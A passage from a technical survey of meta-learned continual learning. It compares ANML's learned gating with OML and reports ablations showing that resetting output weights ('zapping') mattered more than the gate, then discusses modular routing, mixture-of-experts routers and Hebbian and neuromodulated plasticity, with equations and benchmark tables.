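The random reset in step 2 makes the chosen character new to the final layer, as every character will be in the test. Without it, the starting weights would gradually come to recognise all 963 characters, and the inner loop would have little left to learn. The reset also produces larger gradients. Beaulieu and colleagues reset only the chosen character's weights because the network still has to recognise the others in the remember set. The step came from OML, and later researchers named it "zapping".

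The remember set gives the outer loop free access to images of every other character, which a continual learner normally lacks. ANML uses this access only in meta-training. In the test, the network cannot revisit earlier images.

### Six hundred characters in sequence

For the test, Beaulieu and colleagues froze the neuromodulatory network and the prediction network's convolutional layers, so only the final layer could learn. They trained this layer on 600 new characters, one after another, taking one gradient step on each of 15 images per character. By the end, 8,985 steps had passed since the last image of the first character. They then tested the network on five unseen images of each character. They averaged the results over ten meta-trained networks, each tested on ten different sequences.

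They compared ANML with the original OML, which tunes its last two layers during the test, and with a version of OML that tunes only the last layer. To separate forgetting from other difficulties, they also trained each method on the same images in shuffled order, again with a single pass.

| Method | Weights tuned in the test | Accuracy, in sequence | Accuracy, shuffled | Relative loss from sequential order |
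|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANML | About 2 million | 63.8% | 71% | 10% |
| OML, one layer tuned | About 1 million | 44.2% | About 61% | 27% |
| OML, two layers tuned | About 3 million | 18.2% | About 61% | 70% |

The shuffled figures for OML are calculated from the relative losses that Beaulieu and colleagues report. The same calculation gives a loss of 99% for networks with ordinary pretraining or no pretraining.

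ANML's accuracy was 63.8%, while guessing among 600 characters would give less than 0.2%. A network trained from scratch on the same images reached 61.8% only after 20 passes through them in shuffled order. ANML did better than chance on 99.3% of the characters, including early ones it had not seen for thousands of steps. A reimplementation of ANML in *Reset It and Forget It* (Frati, Traft and colleagues, 2023) reached 67%.

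Researchers still use ANML as a point of comparison. *MetaCLBench* (2025), a benchmark for devices with little memory and computing power, covers six methods, including ANML and two that build on it.

ANML's lead over OML may not be due to its gate, because the two differ in other ways. OML's features come from six convolutional layers in a row, while ANML has two parallel stacks of three. ANML also uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Beaulieu and colleagues left it out of OML because it made OML worse. During meta-training, ANML's inner loop can change every layer of the prediction network, whereas OML's never changes the layers that produce the features. Frati and colleagues later matched ANML's accuracy without the gate, and Holla and colleagues found that the gate gave no significant benefit in their language tasks.

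### What the gate learned

The gate learned to respond differently to different characters, however much it contributed to the score. Beaulieu and colleagues tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an image with labelled images and takes a vote among the five most similar. When they measured similarity by the gate values alone, the classifier identified 70.9% of test images, all of characters the outer loop had never used, compared with 24.3% when the gate values came from an untrained neuromodulatory network.

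The same nearest-neighbour test on the prediction network's features gave 57% accuracy before gating and 81.1% after, so gating made the characters easier to tell apart. But the gating network can identify 70.9% of images by itself. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra information it adds about the image, as it might in any larger network, and not from switching parts of the prediction network on and off. The test also doesn't measure forgetting, because a nearest-neighbour classifier keeps all its labelled examples. It measures how well the features separate the characters, and better separation should make forgetting less likely.

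Gating also made the features sparse. Beaulieu and colleagues counted a unit as active if its value was above 0.01. Before gating, 52.8% of the features were active, and afterwards 5.9% were, although 56.9% of the gate's outputs were active. If open gates and active features had been unrelated, they would have coincided for about 30% of the units (0.528 × 0.569). That only 5.9% stayed active suggests that the gate tended to suppress active features. The threshold could also explain part of the drop, since a feature of 0.05 multiplied by a gate of 0.1 falls below 0.01.

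Like OML, ANML had no dead units. Each image activated only a few features, but over the whole test set the activity was spread almost evenly across them all. On the same images, OML's features were sparser than ANML's, with 3.9% active, yet OML forgot more. The degree of sparsity alone therefore cannot explain the results. It also matters which features the images share, as the overlap formula implies.

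### Which choices did the outer loop make?

Beaulieu and colleagues describe ANML as automating the choice of which parts of the network should be active, in which contexts and to what degree. This is accurate, but the choice is one of many in the system:

| Decision | Made by | What happened with an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Which features are active for each image, and how strongly | Outer loop | An untrained gating network separated characters far less well |
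| Starting weights of the prediction network | Outer loop | Ordinary pretraining led to almost complete forgetting |
| Whether to have a gating network | People | OML, which has none, forgot more, but it also differs in other ways |
| Where the gate acts (on one layer) | People | Gating every weight was competitive but needed too many parameters |
| Range of the gate (0 to 1) | People | None reported |
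| Which layers to freeze in the test | People | Tuning the whole prediction network cut accuracy from 63.8% to 31.5% |
| Meta-loss and remember set | People, following OML | Backpropagating through the full sequence was not feasible |
| Reset of one character's output weights | People, following OML | None reported in the ANML experiments |

Other researchers have designed the gate differently. *NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller that adjusts every unit in the main network for each input. The controller sets how much each unit relies on its current weights and how much on a slow average of its past weights. It also sets the slope of the unit's activation function for negative inputs and adds a constant to the unit's output. It can reverse the sign of a unit's weights, which ANML's gate cannot do. Ordinary gradient descent trains the controller together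 with the rest of the network, so there is no outer loop.

Razavi Rohani and colleagues compared this system with ANML on several sequences of tasks. When the task was to memorise random labels for small photographs, it reached 64.7% accuracy and ANML reached 14.3%. When each task introduced new classes of photographs from a reduced version of ImageNet, ANML was slightly ahead, by 88.2% to 86.4%. These tests mainly measure whether a network can keep learning, and the researchers combine their system with stored examples to limit forgetting. The results also depended on a human choice, which was to have the controller apply the same learned function to every unit. Using a controller without this weight sharing lowered accuracy on the random labels from 64.7% to 47.5%.

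In the ANML experiments, the two OML results show most clearly how much a single human choice can matter. Both versions had the same meta-training, and both reached about 61% on shuffled images. They differ only in whether one layer or two could learn during the test, but on 600 characters one version scored 18.2% and the other 44.2%. That gap of 26 percentage points is larger than ANML's lead over the better version, which is just under 20 points.

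The better choice also depended on sequence length. Tuning two layers worked better for up to 150 characters, and tuning one worked better from 300 onwards. OML's outer loop could not have learned this dependence, because the number of layers to tune was outside its search space. The meta-loss also didn't measure performance on long sequences, since each inner loop covered a single character.

Beaulieu and colleagues suggest that architecture search could eventually explore designs of this kind automatically. The search would take a lot of compute if every candidate needed 20,000 outer steps before anyone could measure how much it forgets.

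## Was the learned gating what prevented forgetting?

ANML did not need its gating network. Frati and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on ANML, removed it, repeated the meta-training and reached the same accuracy on 600 new characters. Zapping, the random reset of a character's output weights before each inner loop, was essential. Researchers had written that step into the procedure, and the outer loop could not change it.

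When Javed and White introduced zapping in OML, they considered it non-essential. Frati and colleagues thank Sara Pelivani for pointing out that the gating network was unnecessary.

### Removing one part at a time

Frati and colleagues pre-trained networks with and without the gate, with and without zapping, and with and without meta-gradients, which come from backpropagating through the inner loop. Their ungated network is built like ANML's prediction network, and all its weights can change in both loops.

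Frati and colleagues introduced alternating sequential and batch learning (ASB) to avoid meta-gradients. ASB zaps one character, takes a gradient step on each of its images in turn, and then takes one ordinary step on a mixed batch that also contains other characters. It then continues from the weights it has reached, whereas ANML would return to its starting weights and adjust those. ASB needs much less computation because it never backpropagates through the inner steps. They also tried zapping in ordinary training on shuffled images, where resetting the whole final layer at the start of every pass through the data usually worked best.

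The test used the 600-character sequence from the ANML experiments, and again only the final layer learned. Each figure is an average over 30 runs.

| Pre-training | Without zapping | With zapping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on shuffled images | 42.0% | 56.4% |
| ASB (no meta-gradients) | 42.6% | 57.0% |
| Meta-learned, no gate | 42.2% | 67.6% |
| Meta-learned, with gate (ANML) | 41.5% | 67.0% |

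Adding the gate lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, both with and without zapping. Zapping raised the accuracy of each meta-learned version by about 25 percentage points.

Meta-gradients helped only when combined with zapping. The meta-learned networks beat ASB by about ten points with zapping, but did no better than an ordinary network without it. Zapping alone accounts for 14.4 of the 25.6 points between ordinary training and the best network.

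The 42.0% for ordinary training is also far better than the result from Beaulieu and colleagues, who found almost complete forgetting. The baseline evidently depends heavily on the experimental setup. Frati and colleagues tried seven learning rates for the test phase and kept the best one for each method.

In a second test, Frati and colleagues let every weight learn and showed the new characters in shuffled batches, so forgetting was not an issue. All the zapped networks scored about 78%, and the others scored 69% to 70%. Zapping therefore seems to produce better features for learning new characters in any order. Meta-gradients gave an extra benefit only when the characters came one after another.

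The gate did make a difference in one setting, where it lowered the score. When all the weights could change during the 600-character sequence, the ungated meta-learned network scored 40.3% and ANML scored 25.3%.

### Why resetting the last layer helps

Frati and colleagues suggest that repeatedly relearning a reset class trains the lower layers to produce features from which a fresh final layer can learn quickly.

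The update rule of the final layer shows what such features must look like. Let h be the list of features for an image, w the output weights for its character, and p the probability the network gives to that character. With the cross-entropy loss that Frati and colleagues used, a gradient step of size η adds η(1 − p)h to w. If the features stay roughly constant during the inner loop, the weights after a reset to random values w₀ and a series of steps are

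w = w₀ + η Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) hᵢ.

The score for a new image of the same character, with features h′, is then

w · h′ = w₀ · h′ + η Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)(hᵢ · h′).

The first term is noise from the reset. The network can recognise the character again only if the second term outweighs this noise, which requires images of the same character to have strongly overlapping features. Each step also subtracts η pₘ h from the weights of every other character m, where pₘ is the probability the network gave to m. This lowers the scores of other characters on images whose features overlap with h, which raises the loss on the mixed batch. Low loss after a reset therefore requires features that are similar within a character and different between characters.

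The factor 1 − p also explains why a reset enlarges the gradients. For a character the network has already learned, p might be 0.99 and the factor 0.01. After a reset, p is usually close to 0 and the factor close to 1, so the step is up to a hundred times larger.

ASB has no outer loop, but its lower layers also receive their training signal through the newly randomised weights. These layers cannot become tuned to one set of final-layer weights, because those weights keep changing. Frati and colleagues think this may work partly like dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that they depend less on one another.

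### Photographs and a larger network

The ranking changed on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs. Frati and colleagues trained each network on 20 new classes in sequence, using 30 images per class. Random guessing among the 20 classes would give 5% accuracy.

| Pre-training | Without zapping | With zapping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on shuffled images | 6.3% | 7.3% |
| ASB (no meta-gradients) | 22.0% | 30.2% |
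| Meta-learned, no gate | 21.0% | 23.3% |

Here most of the improvement came from alternating between single classes and mixed batches (ASB). Zapping helped ASB by eight points but did little for ordinary training, and the best network used no meta-gradients. The zapped meta-learned network may have trained badly, since it reached only 17.1% on its pre-training classes and its results varied widely between runs. Frati and colleagues did not run ANML on these photographs.

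Accuracy on the pre-training classes, the usual validation score for choosing a network, poorly predicted accuracy on the new sequence. Ordinary training with zapping scored highest on the pre-training classes, at 47.5%, but ended up with 7.3% on the new sequence, one of the worst results.

They also tried VGG-16, a much larger image network with 16 layers of weights, on Omni-image, which is organized like Omniglot (1,000 classes of 20 similar images) but contains photographs. Zapping raised accuracy on new classes from 22.7% to 33.1% after ordinary training and from 24.9% to 31.0% after ASB. On Mini-ImageNet the gains were under two points. These experiments used shuffled images, so they show that zapping can help a larger network learn new classes, but not that it stops such a network from forgetting.

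### What a good score hides

ANML's meta-training used the same reset in every outer step, so the search could not show how much depended on it. The comparison with OML could not show this either, because OML also used the reset.

Studying the trained gate could not reveal either that the prediction network can learn equally good features without one. Researchers could discover this only by removing the gate and training again. The trained gate's outputs clearly distinguished characters, which made it plausible that the gate was responsible for the accuracy. The result shows that the gate is dispensable, though it may still have contributed inside a trained ANML, where the other layers had developed alongside it.

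Another team's paper, *MetaCLBench*, hints at the same thing. It reports "minimal differences" between ANML and OML in preliminary tests with matching architectures, with ANML slightly ahead, but gives no figures for this comparison.

*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) provides a further case in which a hand-written ingredient decided the outcome. Its method, Automated Continual Learning (ACL), has no separate network for gating activity. Some of its layers rewrite their own weights as they read labelled images, and the outer loop trains the weights they start from. In simplified form, each image changes the weight matrix W by

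ΔW = σ(β)(v − v̄) ⊗ k.

The layer computes all these quantities from its input and its current weights. The vector k determines where in the matrix to write, v is the new content, and v̄ is what the matrix currently returns for k. The number σ(β), between 0 and 1, is a learning rate. Because this rate depends on the input, ACL still has a kind of selective plasticity, though it doesn't scale the activity of units.

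The outer loss for two tasks, A and B, has three terms, which measure the network's error on A after learning A, on B after learning B, and on A again after learning B. When the researchers left out the last term, accuracy on A fell to about 20% after the network learned B, which is chance level for five classes. The loss on old tasks rose during meta-training just as the network became able to learn new ones. Gradient descent had found learning rules that overwrite earlier knowledge, apparently because they are easier to find than rules that preserve it. The researchers had to build retention into the objective by hand, as Javed and White had done with the remember set.

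With that term and further meta-training on sequences of five tasks, ACL reached 84.3% on a standard test in which a network learns the ten MNIST digits two at a time and must then choose among all ten. OML scored 34.2%, even with a tuned number of learning steps. ACL did worse on harder images, scoring 68.3% on a reduced version of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, even with the help of a large pretrained vision network. Methods that learn short prompts for such a network score 84% to 87% on the more difficult full version.

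### Evidence that gates can help

Frati and colleagues tested one gate on one layer of a small network that classified handwritten characters, so their result doesn't rule out that other gates prevent forgetting. Even random gates greatly reduced forgetting in earlier work by Masse and colleagues, although those gates relied on a task label.

NeuMoSync, the system in which a controller adjusts every unit for each input, is a better test of learned gating because Razavi Rohani and colleagues removed its parts in turn. Of the controller's signals, the one that scales a unit's current weights mattered most. When they removed the controller and let each unit learn fixed values for the same adjustments, accuracy dropped sharply. The extra parameters were therefore not enough by themselves, and the network benefited from setting them jointly and according to the input.

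The results of further comparisons with ANML again depended on the kind of task. When each task rearranged the pixels of the MNIST digits, NeuMoSync averaged 74.4% and ANML 47.2%. When each task added five new classes of photographs from CIFAR-100, ANML was slightly ahead, at 80.1% to 78.7%. Razavi Rohani and colleagues suggest that ANML's meta-training against forgetting may make it too stable to adapt quickly. They also note that a learned starting point helps little when tasks share no useful features, as with random labels.

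Razavi Rohani and colleagues also measured forgetting. They gave several methods a store of 4,000 old examples to practise on and tested the methods on earlier tasks at the end.

| Accuracy on earlier tasks | Stored examples only | NeuMoSync with stored examples | Hard Attention to the Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged MNIST digits | 63.0% | 64.0% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-10 in parts | 61.6% | 66.5% | 58.4% |
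| CIFAR-100 in parts | 7.4% | 18.9% | 25.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet in parts | 32.2% | 41.0% | 51.6% |

NeuMoSync improved on stored examples alone in every row, though barely in the first. Some of the improvement may come from its slow average of past weights, which is itself a form of memory. Hard Attention to the Task, which learns a gate for each task label, remembered more on the two largest sets of photographs. But protecting old knowledge can leave a network with too little freedom to learn, and this method learned late tasks on the rearranged digits poorly, averaging 25.8% over the last quarter of them, compared with 75.6% for NeuMoSync.

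### Does training find the right division of labour?

A gate is useful only if it sends related inputs to the same parts of the network and keeps unrelated ones apart. Nobody knows the ideal division for real data, so Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, made artificial data with a known ideal division.

In the simplest version, each example contains two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a context c that selects one of R rules. Each rule is a different weighted sum:

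y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂.

The modular networks have R modules, one for each rule, and combine their outputs as

y = Σₘ pₘ yₘ,

where yₘ is the output of module m and pₘ is its share of the result. Ideally, each rule would have its own module.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on 2 to 32 rules, including versions with recurrent and attention modules. Some were single large networks. Others learned the shares pₘ from either the whole input or c alone. In the rest, the researchers set the shares correctly by hand.

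The networks with hand-set shares performed best most often. Networks with learned shares performed only slightly better than a single network, and the gap between learned and hand-set shares was clearest when there were many rules. With few rules, a single network sometimes did best. Computing the shares from c alone helped, but gradient descent still did not find the ideal division, even though the architecture allowed it.

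One common failure was collapse, in which some modules are hardly used while others handle several rules. Mittal and colleagues measure the worst case as 1 − R × p_min, where p_min is the average share of the least-used module. If four modules have average shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the result is 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. Equal use gives 0, and an idle module gives 1. Collapse worsened as the number of rules grew.

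*Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) traces the difficulty to a chicken-and-egg problem. At the start of training, the modules are untrained, so the router (the part that assigns inputs to modules) has no good basis for choosing between them. But the modules cannot specialise while the router assigns inputs at random. Once one module performs slightly better, the router sends it more inputs, and the extra training makes it an even better choice. Collapse also makes the router's task easier, because its choices stop changing.

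Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular networks need further built-in guidance, such as a penalty for using modules unevenly. A later project that also involved Lajoie changed how the network finds its gates. *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning* (Njupoun, Richards and colleagues, 2026) presents GaTaP, which gives every layer several parallel subnetworks and scales each unit of each subnetwork separately. The inner loop calculates each task's gates from labelled examples, using a direct formula that sets weakly supported gates to exactly 0. The outer loop then trains the shared weights with those gates in place.

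GaTaP learned a sequence of tasks that each involved telling two MNIST digits apart. Its final accuracy on earlier tasks was 97.8%, compared with 30.1% for ordinary backpropagation and 45.6% for elastic weight consolidation, the stabilisation method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues. After learning to tell 3 from 4 and 5 from 6, for instance, it could also tell 3 from 6 by recalculating only its gates. Its accuracy on such new pairings averaged 95.6%. Tasks with a digit in common had more similar gates than tasks with none.

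This is the strongest evidence here that gates can preserve and reuse skills, but the comparison gives GaTaP an advantage. In the main test, it recalculated its gates from 64 labelled examples, which also reveal which pair of digits is being tested. GaTaP also replaces backpropagation with a different learning rule, so the gates may not explain the whole result.

### Routers in large language models

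Learned gating is now common in large language models, in the form of mixture-of-experts layers. Such a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). In a typical version, the router multiplies the token's features x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert. The output is

y = Σ_{i in T(x)} gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x),

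where T(x) contains the k experts with the highest scores, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the weights gᵢ(x) come from rescaling the selected scores so that they are positive and add up to 1. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the usual exponential rescaling (softmax) gives the first two experts weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The other two do not run.

An expert that does not run on a token contributes nothing to the output for that token and learns nothing from it through this layer. This is a strict form of selective activation and plasticity, but its main purpose is to save computation, because a model can have many weights and use only a fraction of them for each token. Ordinary gradient descent trains the router and the experts together, without an outer loop.

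People still decide how many experts there are, how large each one is, and how many run at a time. Mixtral, an open-weight model from 2023, has eight experts per layer and runs two. People also write the rule that prevents collapse. One widely used rule, from the Switch Transformer (2021), adds a multiple of

N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

to the loss, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. The expression equals 1 when tokens are spread evenly and approaches N when they all go to one expert. Engineers choose how heavily to weight it. A strong push towards even use also discourages devoting an expert to a rare subject, because that expert would get too few tokens.

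The evidence that experts specialise by subject, with one for law and another for chemistry, is mixed. An early analysis of Mixtral found that routing hardly varied between parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts from different sources, and seemed to follow syntax more than topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeats the analysis on a newer model and again finds little variation overall, although some experts were used much more often for particular parts. It proposes that an expert handles many small, unrelated subjects. If these are scattered across the collection, the expert will look unspecialised when researchers sort the text by source.

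*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports clearer signs of specialisation by looking at individual units inside the experts. For every subject and layer examined, some experts held more than their share of the units associated with that subject. Those experts also tended to receive more text on the subject, with median rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. Both findings can be true, since an expert may process more than its share of the text on one subject even if most of the text it processes is on others.

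The answer also depends on what counts as specialisation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) measures the tokens an expert receives separately from the words its output makes more likely. An expert could receive a broad mixture of text and still have a narrow effect on the model's predictions.

None of these measurements can establish how much a model gains from learning its routes. ANML's gate also responded differently to different characters, but the network performed just as well without it. The equivalent experiment for a language model would be to retrain it with fixed or random routes, keeping the experts and the amount of computation the same.

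## What are networks made of, and does the choice matter?

ANML turned out not to need its gate, which was one of its "materials". Beaulieu and colleagues took this term from Clune, who uses it for the kinds of parts a network can be built from. Materials include the kinds of units and connections, and the rules by which connections change. Architecture is the way these parts are arranged. For example, two networks could each have 200 units, with the same wiring and starting weights, but differ in their materials because one's connections stay fixed while it performs a task and the other's strengthen with use.

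Clune calls the choice of materials "a hyperparameter of the meta-learning algorithm" and says it will probably be searched for eventually. Until then, the results of meta-learning may depend on how well people choose them.

### Connections that strengthen with use

In an ordinary recurrent network, each unit computes its next activation from the previous activations of the units that feed it:

xⱼ(t) = σ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ(t−1)).

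Because the weights wᵢⱼ stay fixed during a task, the activations have to serve for both memory and computation.

Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, gave each connection a second part that changes during the task. They replaced the weight wᵢⱼ with

wᵢⱼ + αᵢⱼHᵢⱼ(t),

where the Hebbian trace H is a running average of the joint activity of the two units:

Hᵢⱼ(t+1) = (1 − η)Hᵢⱼ(t) + η xᵢ(t−1)xⱼ(t).

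The trace starts at zero in every episode. The number α determines how strongly the trace affects the connection, and η determines how quickly the trace changes. The outer loop learns w, α and η by gradient descent. People chose the form of the rule, including the multiplication of the two activities.

For example, suppose a connection has w = 0.3, α = 2, η = 0.1 and a trace of zero. If the sending unit's activation is 0.5 and the receiving unit's is 0.8, the trace becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the total weight rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.38. If both activations then drop to zero, the trace shrinks by 10% at each step, so the memory fades. To make memories last longer, Miconi and colleagues used Oja's rule, which changes the trace by ηxⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼHᵢⱼ). This change is zero when the receiving unit's activation is zero, so the trace keeps its value.

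They compared the two materials on a memory task. The network saw five random patterns of 1,000 bits each, then received one of them with half its bits blanked out and had to restore the rest. A plastic network with 1,001 units got fewer than 1% of the bits wrong after about 200 training episodes. The researchers could not get a non-plastic network to do the task at all, so they reduced it to two patterns of 50 bits:

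| Network | Units | Result on the smaller task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent | 2,050 | Error stayed high |
| LSTM | 2,050 | Solved imperfectly after about 500,000 episodes |
| Plastic recurrent | 51 | Mean error below 0.01 within 2,000 episodes |

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network whose units have built-in gates for storing and discarding information.

The plastic network has only 51 activations, one per unit, but it has much more room for memory because each of its 51 × 51 = 2,601 connections has its own trace. The task also suits plastic connections particularly well. Hand-designed Hebbian networks had been completing patterns of this kind since 1982, and Miconi and colleagues chose the task partly to check that gradient descent could match them.

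On other tasks, plastic connections gave a smaller advantage or helped only under certain conditions. When a network had to learn five new Omniglot characters from one example each, plastic connections in the last layer gave 98.3% accuracy. MAML had scored 98.7% with a similar network that had no plastic connections. In a maze with a hidden reward, plastic networks collected more reward than ordinary ones, but only if the outer loop could tune a separate α for each connection. When all the connections shared a single learned α, performance levelled off early.

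### Letting the network control its own learning

A Hebbian connection changes whenever its two units are active, even if their activity led to a mistake. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, gave the network control over these changes. One of its output units produces a signal M(t), which takes the place of the fixed learning rate:

Hᵢⱼ(t+1) = clip(Hᵢⱼ(t) + M(t)xᵢ(t−1)xⱼ(t)).

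The clip function keeps the trace between −1 and 1. With activations of 0.5 and 0.8, a signal M of 0.5 raises the trace by 0.2, a signal of 0 leaves it unchanged, and a signal of −0.5 lowers it by 0.2. The network can therefore strengthen, protect or weaken a connection. Unlike ANML's gate, M does not directly affect the units' activity.

A reward often arrives some time after the activity that earned it. In a second version of the rule, joint activity first goes into a temporary record E, which fades:

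Eᵢⱼ(t+1) = (1 − η)Eᵢⱼ(t) + η xᵢ(t−1)xⱼ(t).

The trace then changes by M(t)Eᵢⱼ(t), so a signal at the time of the reward can still act on connections that were active shortly before. Miconi and colleagues modelled this on dopamine, which in animal brains can affect connections that were active up to about a second earlier.

The task used to compare these networks imitates an experiment in animal learning. Each episode began with four random 20-bit cues, one of which was the hidden target. In each of about 15 trials, the network saw two cues and had to report whether the target was among them. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Every version of the network had 200 recurrent units and received the previous reward as an input. Over ten runs, the networks with neuromodulated plasticity learned the task, while those with plain Hebbian plasticity or fixed weights failed.

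In language modelling, the same materials made only a small difference. The experiment used LSTMs trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Their performance is given as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. All four versions had 4.8 million parameters, and each figure is an average over 16 runs.

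| Material | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 104.26 |
| With Hebbian plasticity | 103.80 |
| With neuromodulated plasticity | 102.65 |
| With neuromodulation acting on recent activity | 102.48 |

The improvement is only 1.7%. In a larger model with 24.2 million parameters, neuromodulated plasticity lowered perplexity from 62.48 to 61.44, also 1.7%. These gains are statistically reliable, at least in the smaller model, but LSTMs were already good at this task. The cue task required the network to connect new, arbitrary patterns with rewards within a single episode, and there what the network was made of determined whether it learned anything.

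### One learning signal or two

Miconi and colleagues used a single signal M in their reward tasks and proposed adding more, since the brain appears to have several. *AutoHebb* compares networks with one such signal to networks with two. These networks have no recurrent connections, so they can carry information from one trial to the next only in their plastic weights. After each answer, a control network receives the activity of the main network's last hidden layer and feedback on whether the answer was right. It then produces a signal that scales the Hebbian changes.

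The tasks test whether a network can draw conclusions about pairs it has never seen:

- **Ranking.** Eight items have a hidden order. The network practises on neighbouring pairs, such as A and B or B and C, for 20 trials. It must then judge more distant pairs, such as B and E.
- **Grouping.** Nine items belong to three hidden groups. If the network learns that A goes with B and B with C, it should infer that A goes with C.
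- **Linking.** The network learns two rankings of four items each, then learns that the last item of one outranks the first item of the other. It should combine them into a single ranking of eight.
- **Both tasks.** The network learns a ranking and then a grouping, with no label for either, and the test covers both.

Guessing gives 50% in every column of this table:

| Method | Ranking | Grouping | Linking | Both: ranking | Both: grouping |
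|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 69.7% | 50.2% | 62.1% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| ANML | 70.2% | 83.1% | 60.1% | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| Hebbian, no neuromodulation | 87.8% | 84.4% | 83.8% | 71.6% | 51.9% |
| AutoHebb, one signal | 90.4% | 94.5% | 91.8% | 70.0% | 56.7% |
| AutoHebb, two signals | 98.6% | 93.3% | 97.6% | 87.7% | 77.2% |

The Hebbian networks without neuromodulation received the right-or-wrong feedback as an ordinary input. Switching from these to AutoHebb with one signal helped most with grouping, where accuracy rose by about ten points. Adding a second signal did not help with grouping alone, but it improved ranking by eight points. It helped most when the network had to learn both tasks, though the size of that gain is uncertain because the one-signal scores in that setting come from only three trained networks and varied widely. The one-signal ranking score there was 70.0%, plus or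 minus about 21 points.

The update formula suggests why a second signal could help. Suppose that a connection joins two units with activities h and h′. With one signal m, a trial changes its weight by

Aηm hh′,

where A is the learned plasticity of that connection. If one connection has twice the A of another, it always learns twice as much from the same activity. In the two-signal version, each signal has its own set of plastic weights, and the total change is

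(Aη₁m₁ + Bη₂m₂)hh′.

The balance between connections can now shift from trial to trial. If one connection has A = 1 and B = 0, and another has A = 0 and B = 1, the first signal changes only the first connection and the second signal only the second. A network could therefore store rankings in some connections and groupings in others.

The researchers did not analyse the two-signal networks, so whether they work this way is unknown. The second set of plastic weights does not in itself increase the network's memory capacity, because the network uses only the sum of the two sets. But it adds parameters for the outer loop to train, and these may have made good solutions easier to find.

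The comparison with other methods also has limits. The researchers tuned the competing methods on the ranking task and reused those settings on the other tasks, but AutoHebb had a separate outer learning rate for ranking. They tested no recurrent networks or transformers.

They did analyze some one-signal networks, and found that the location of the plastic connections also matters. The simplest network that could learn a ranking had a single plastic layer. It gave each item a score, and after a mistake it changed only the scores of the two items it had just seen, which is not enough to link two rankings. Suppose A, B, C and D have scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and so do E, F, G and H. When the network learns that D outranks E, it adjusts those two scores, but C still has 2 and F still has 3, so it wrongly places F above C.

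The networks that could link rankings had plastic connections in two successive layers. The first layer stored which items had appeared together, and the second stored the outcomes. A correction to D and E could therefore also move the items associated with them. The researchers could not get linking to work with one plastic layer, though they have not proved it impossible. Both designs used the same material, so the difference in what they could do came from the architecture.

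### Can a search choose the materials?

In all these systems, the outer loop tunes the strength of plasticity but cannot change the form of the rule. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) uses neuromodulation without any outer loop. Each unit has a gain that multiplies its incoming weights. The gain rises after a surprising error and then decays to normal. A gain of 2 doubles both the gradient for the underlying weights and the effect of their change, so the multiplied weights move four times as far. The researchers chose the measure of surprise and the form of the decay themselves. Their method reduced the brief drop in accuracy on old tasks that occurs when a new task begins.

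Other work leaves more to a search. *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (2025) describes a simulation in which evolution changed the mix of two kinds of plasticity, Hebbian and heterosynaptic. In heterosynaptic plasticity, signals from additional neurons influence how a connection changes. The paper reports that, in a system of four neurons, the share of neurons with heterosynaptic updates rose from 0.5 to 0.9. But both kinds followed from a single rule that the researchers had written, which multiplied a neuron's first and last activations, so evolution chose between the two behaviours that this rule allowed.

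*Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) keeps simple plasticity rules fixed and evolves the wiring. It contrasts this with work from 2020 that used randomly initialised networks and evolved the plasticity of their connections. If both approaches work, a better architecture can partly make up for a simpler learning rule, and vice versa.

The same paper discusses an awkward 2003 finding by Kenneth Stanley and colleagues that evolving recurrent networks with fixed weights worked better than evolving local plasticity rules. The paper argues that the finding applies only to rules that depend on the activity of two units and ignore reward. Its own rules multiply each weight change by the reward, much as Miconi and colleagues multiply it by M.

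However, some recent evidence does not favour plasticity. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) tested it on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing itself upwards. The experimenters doubled the mass of the lower link at step 50, so a network that could adapt during the task should have had an advantage. Networks that evolved plasticity along with their architecture reached a median score of 0.775, and those that evolved only architecture reached 0.786, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But evolution took ten generations to reach a score of 0.75 with plasticity and only three without it. Evolution without plasticity had found architectures that could handle both masses with fixed weights.

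### What a network can express and what a search can find

A general reason to doubt that materials matter is that ordinary ones may already be able to express every way of learning, in which case new ones cannot add any. There is a proof that recurrent networks can in principle encode any learning algorithm, and Clune cites another proof for MAML.

These proofs show what is possible with unlimited resources. A real network has a fixed number of units and stores its activations with limited precision, so it may be too small to hold the solution. Even if it is large enough, the outer loop still has to find the right weights. A solution is expressible if some setting of the weights would produce it, and findable if the outer loop can reach such a setting with the computation available.

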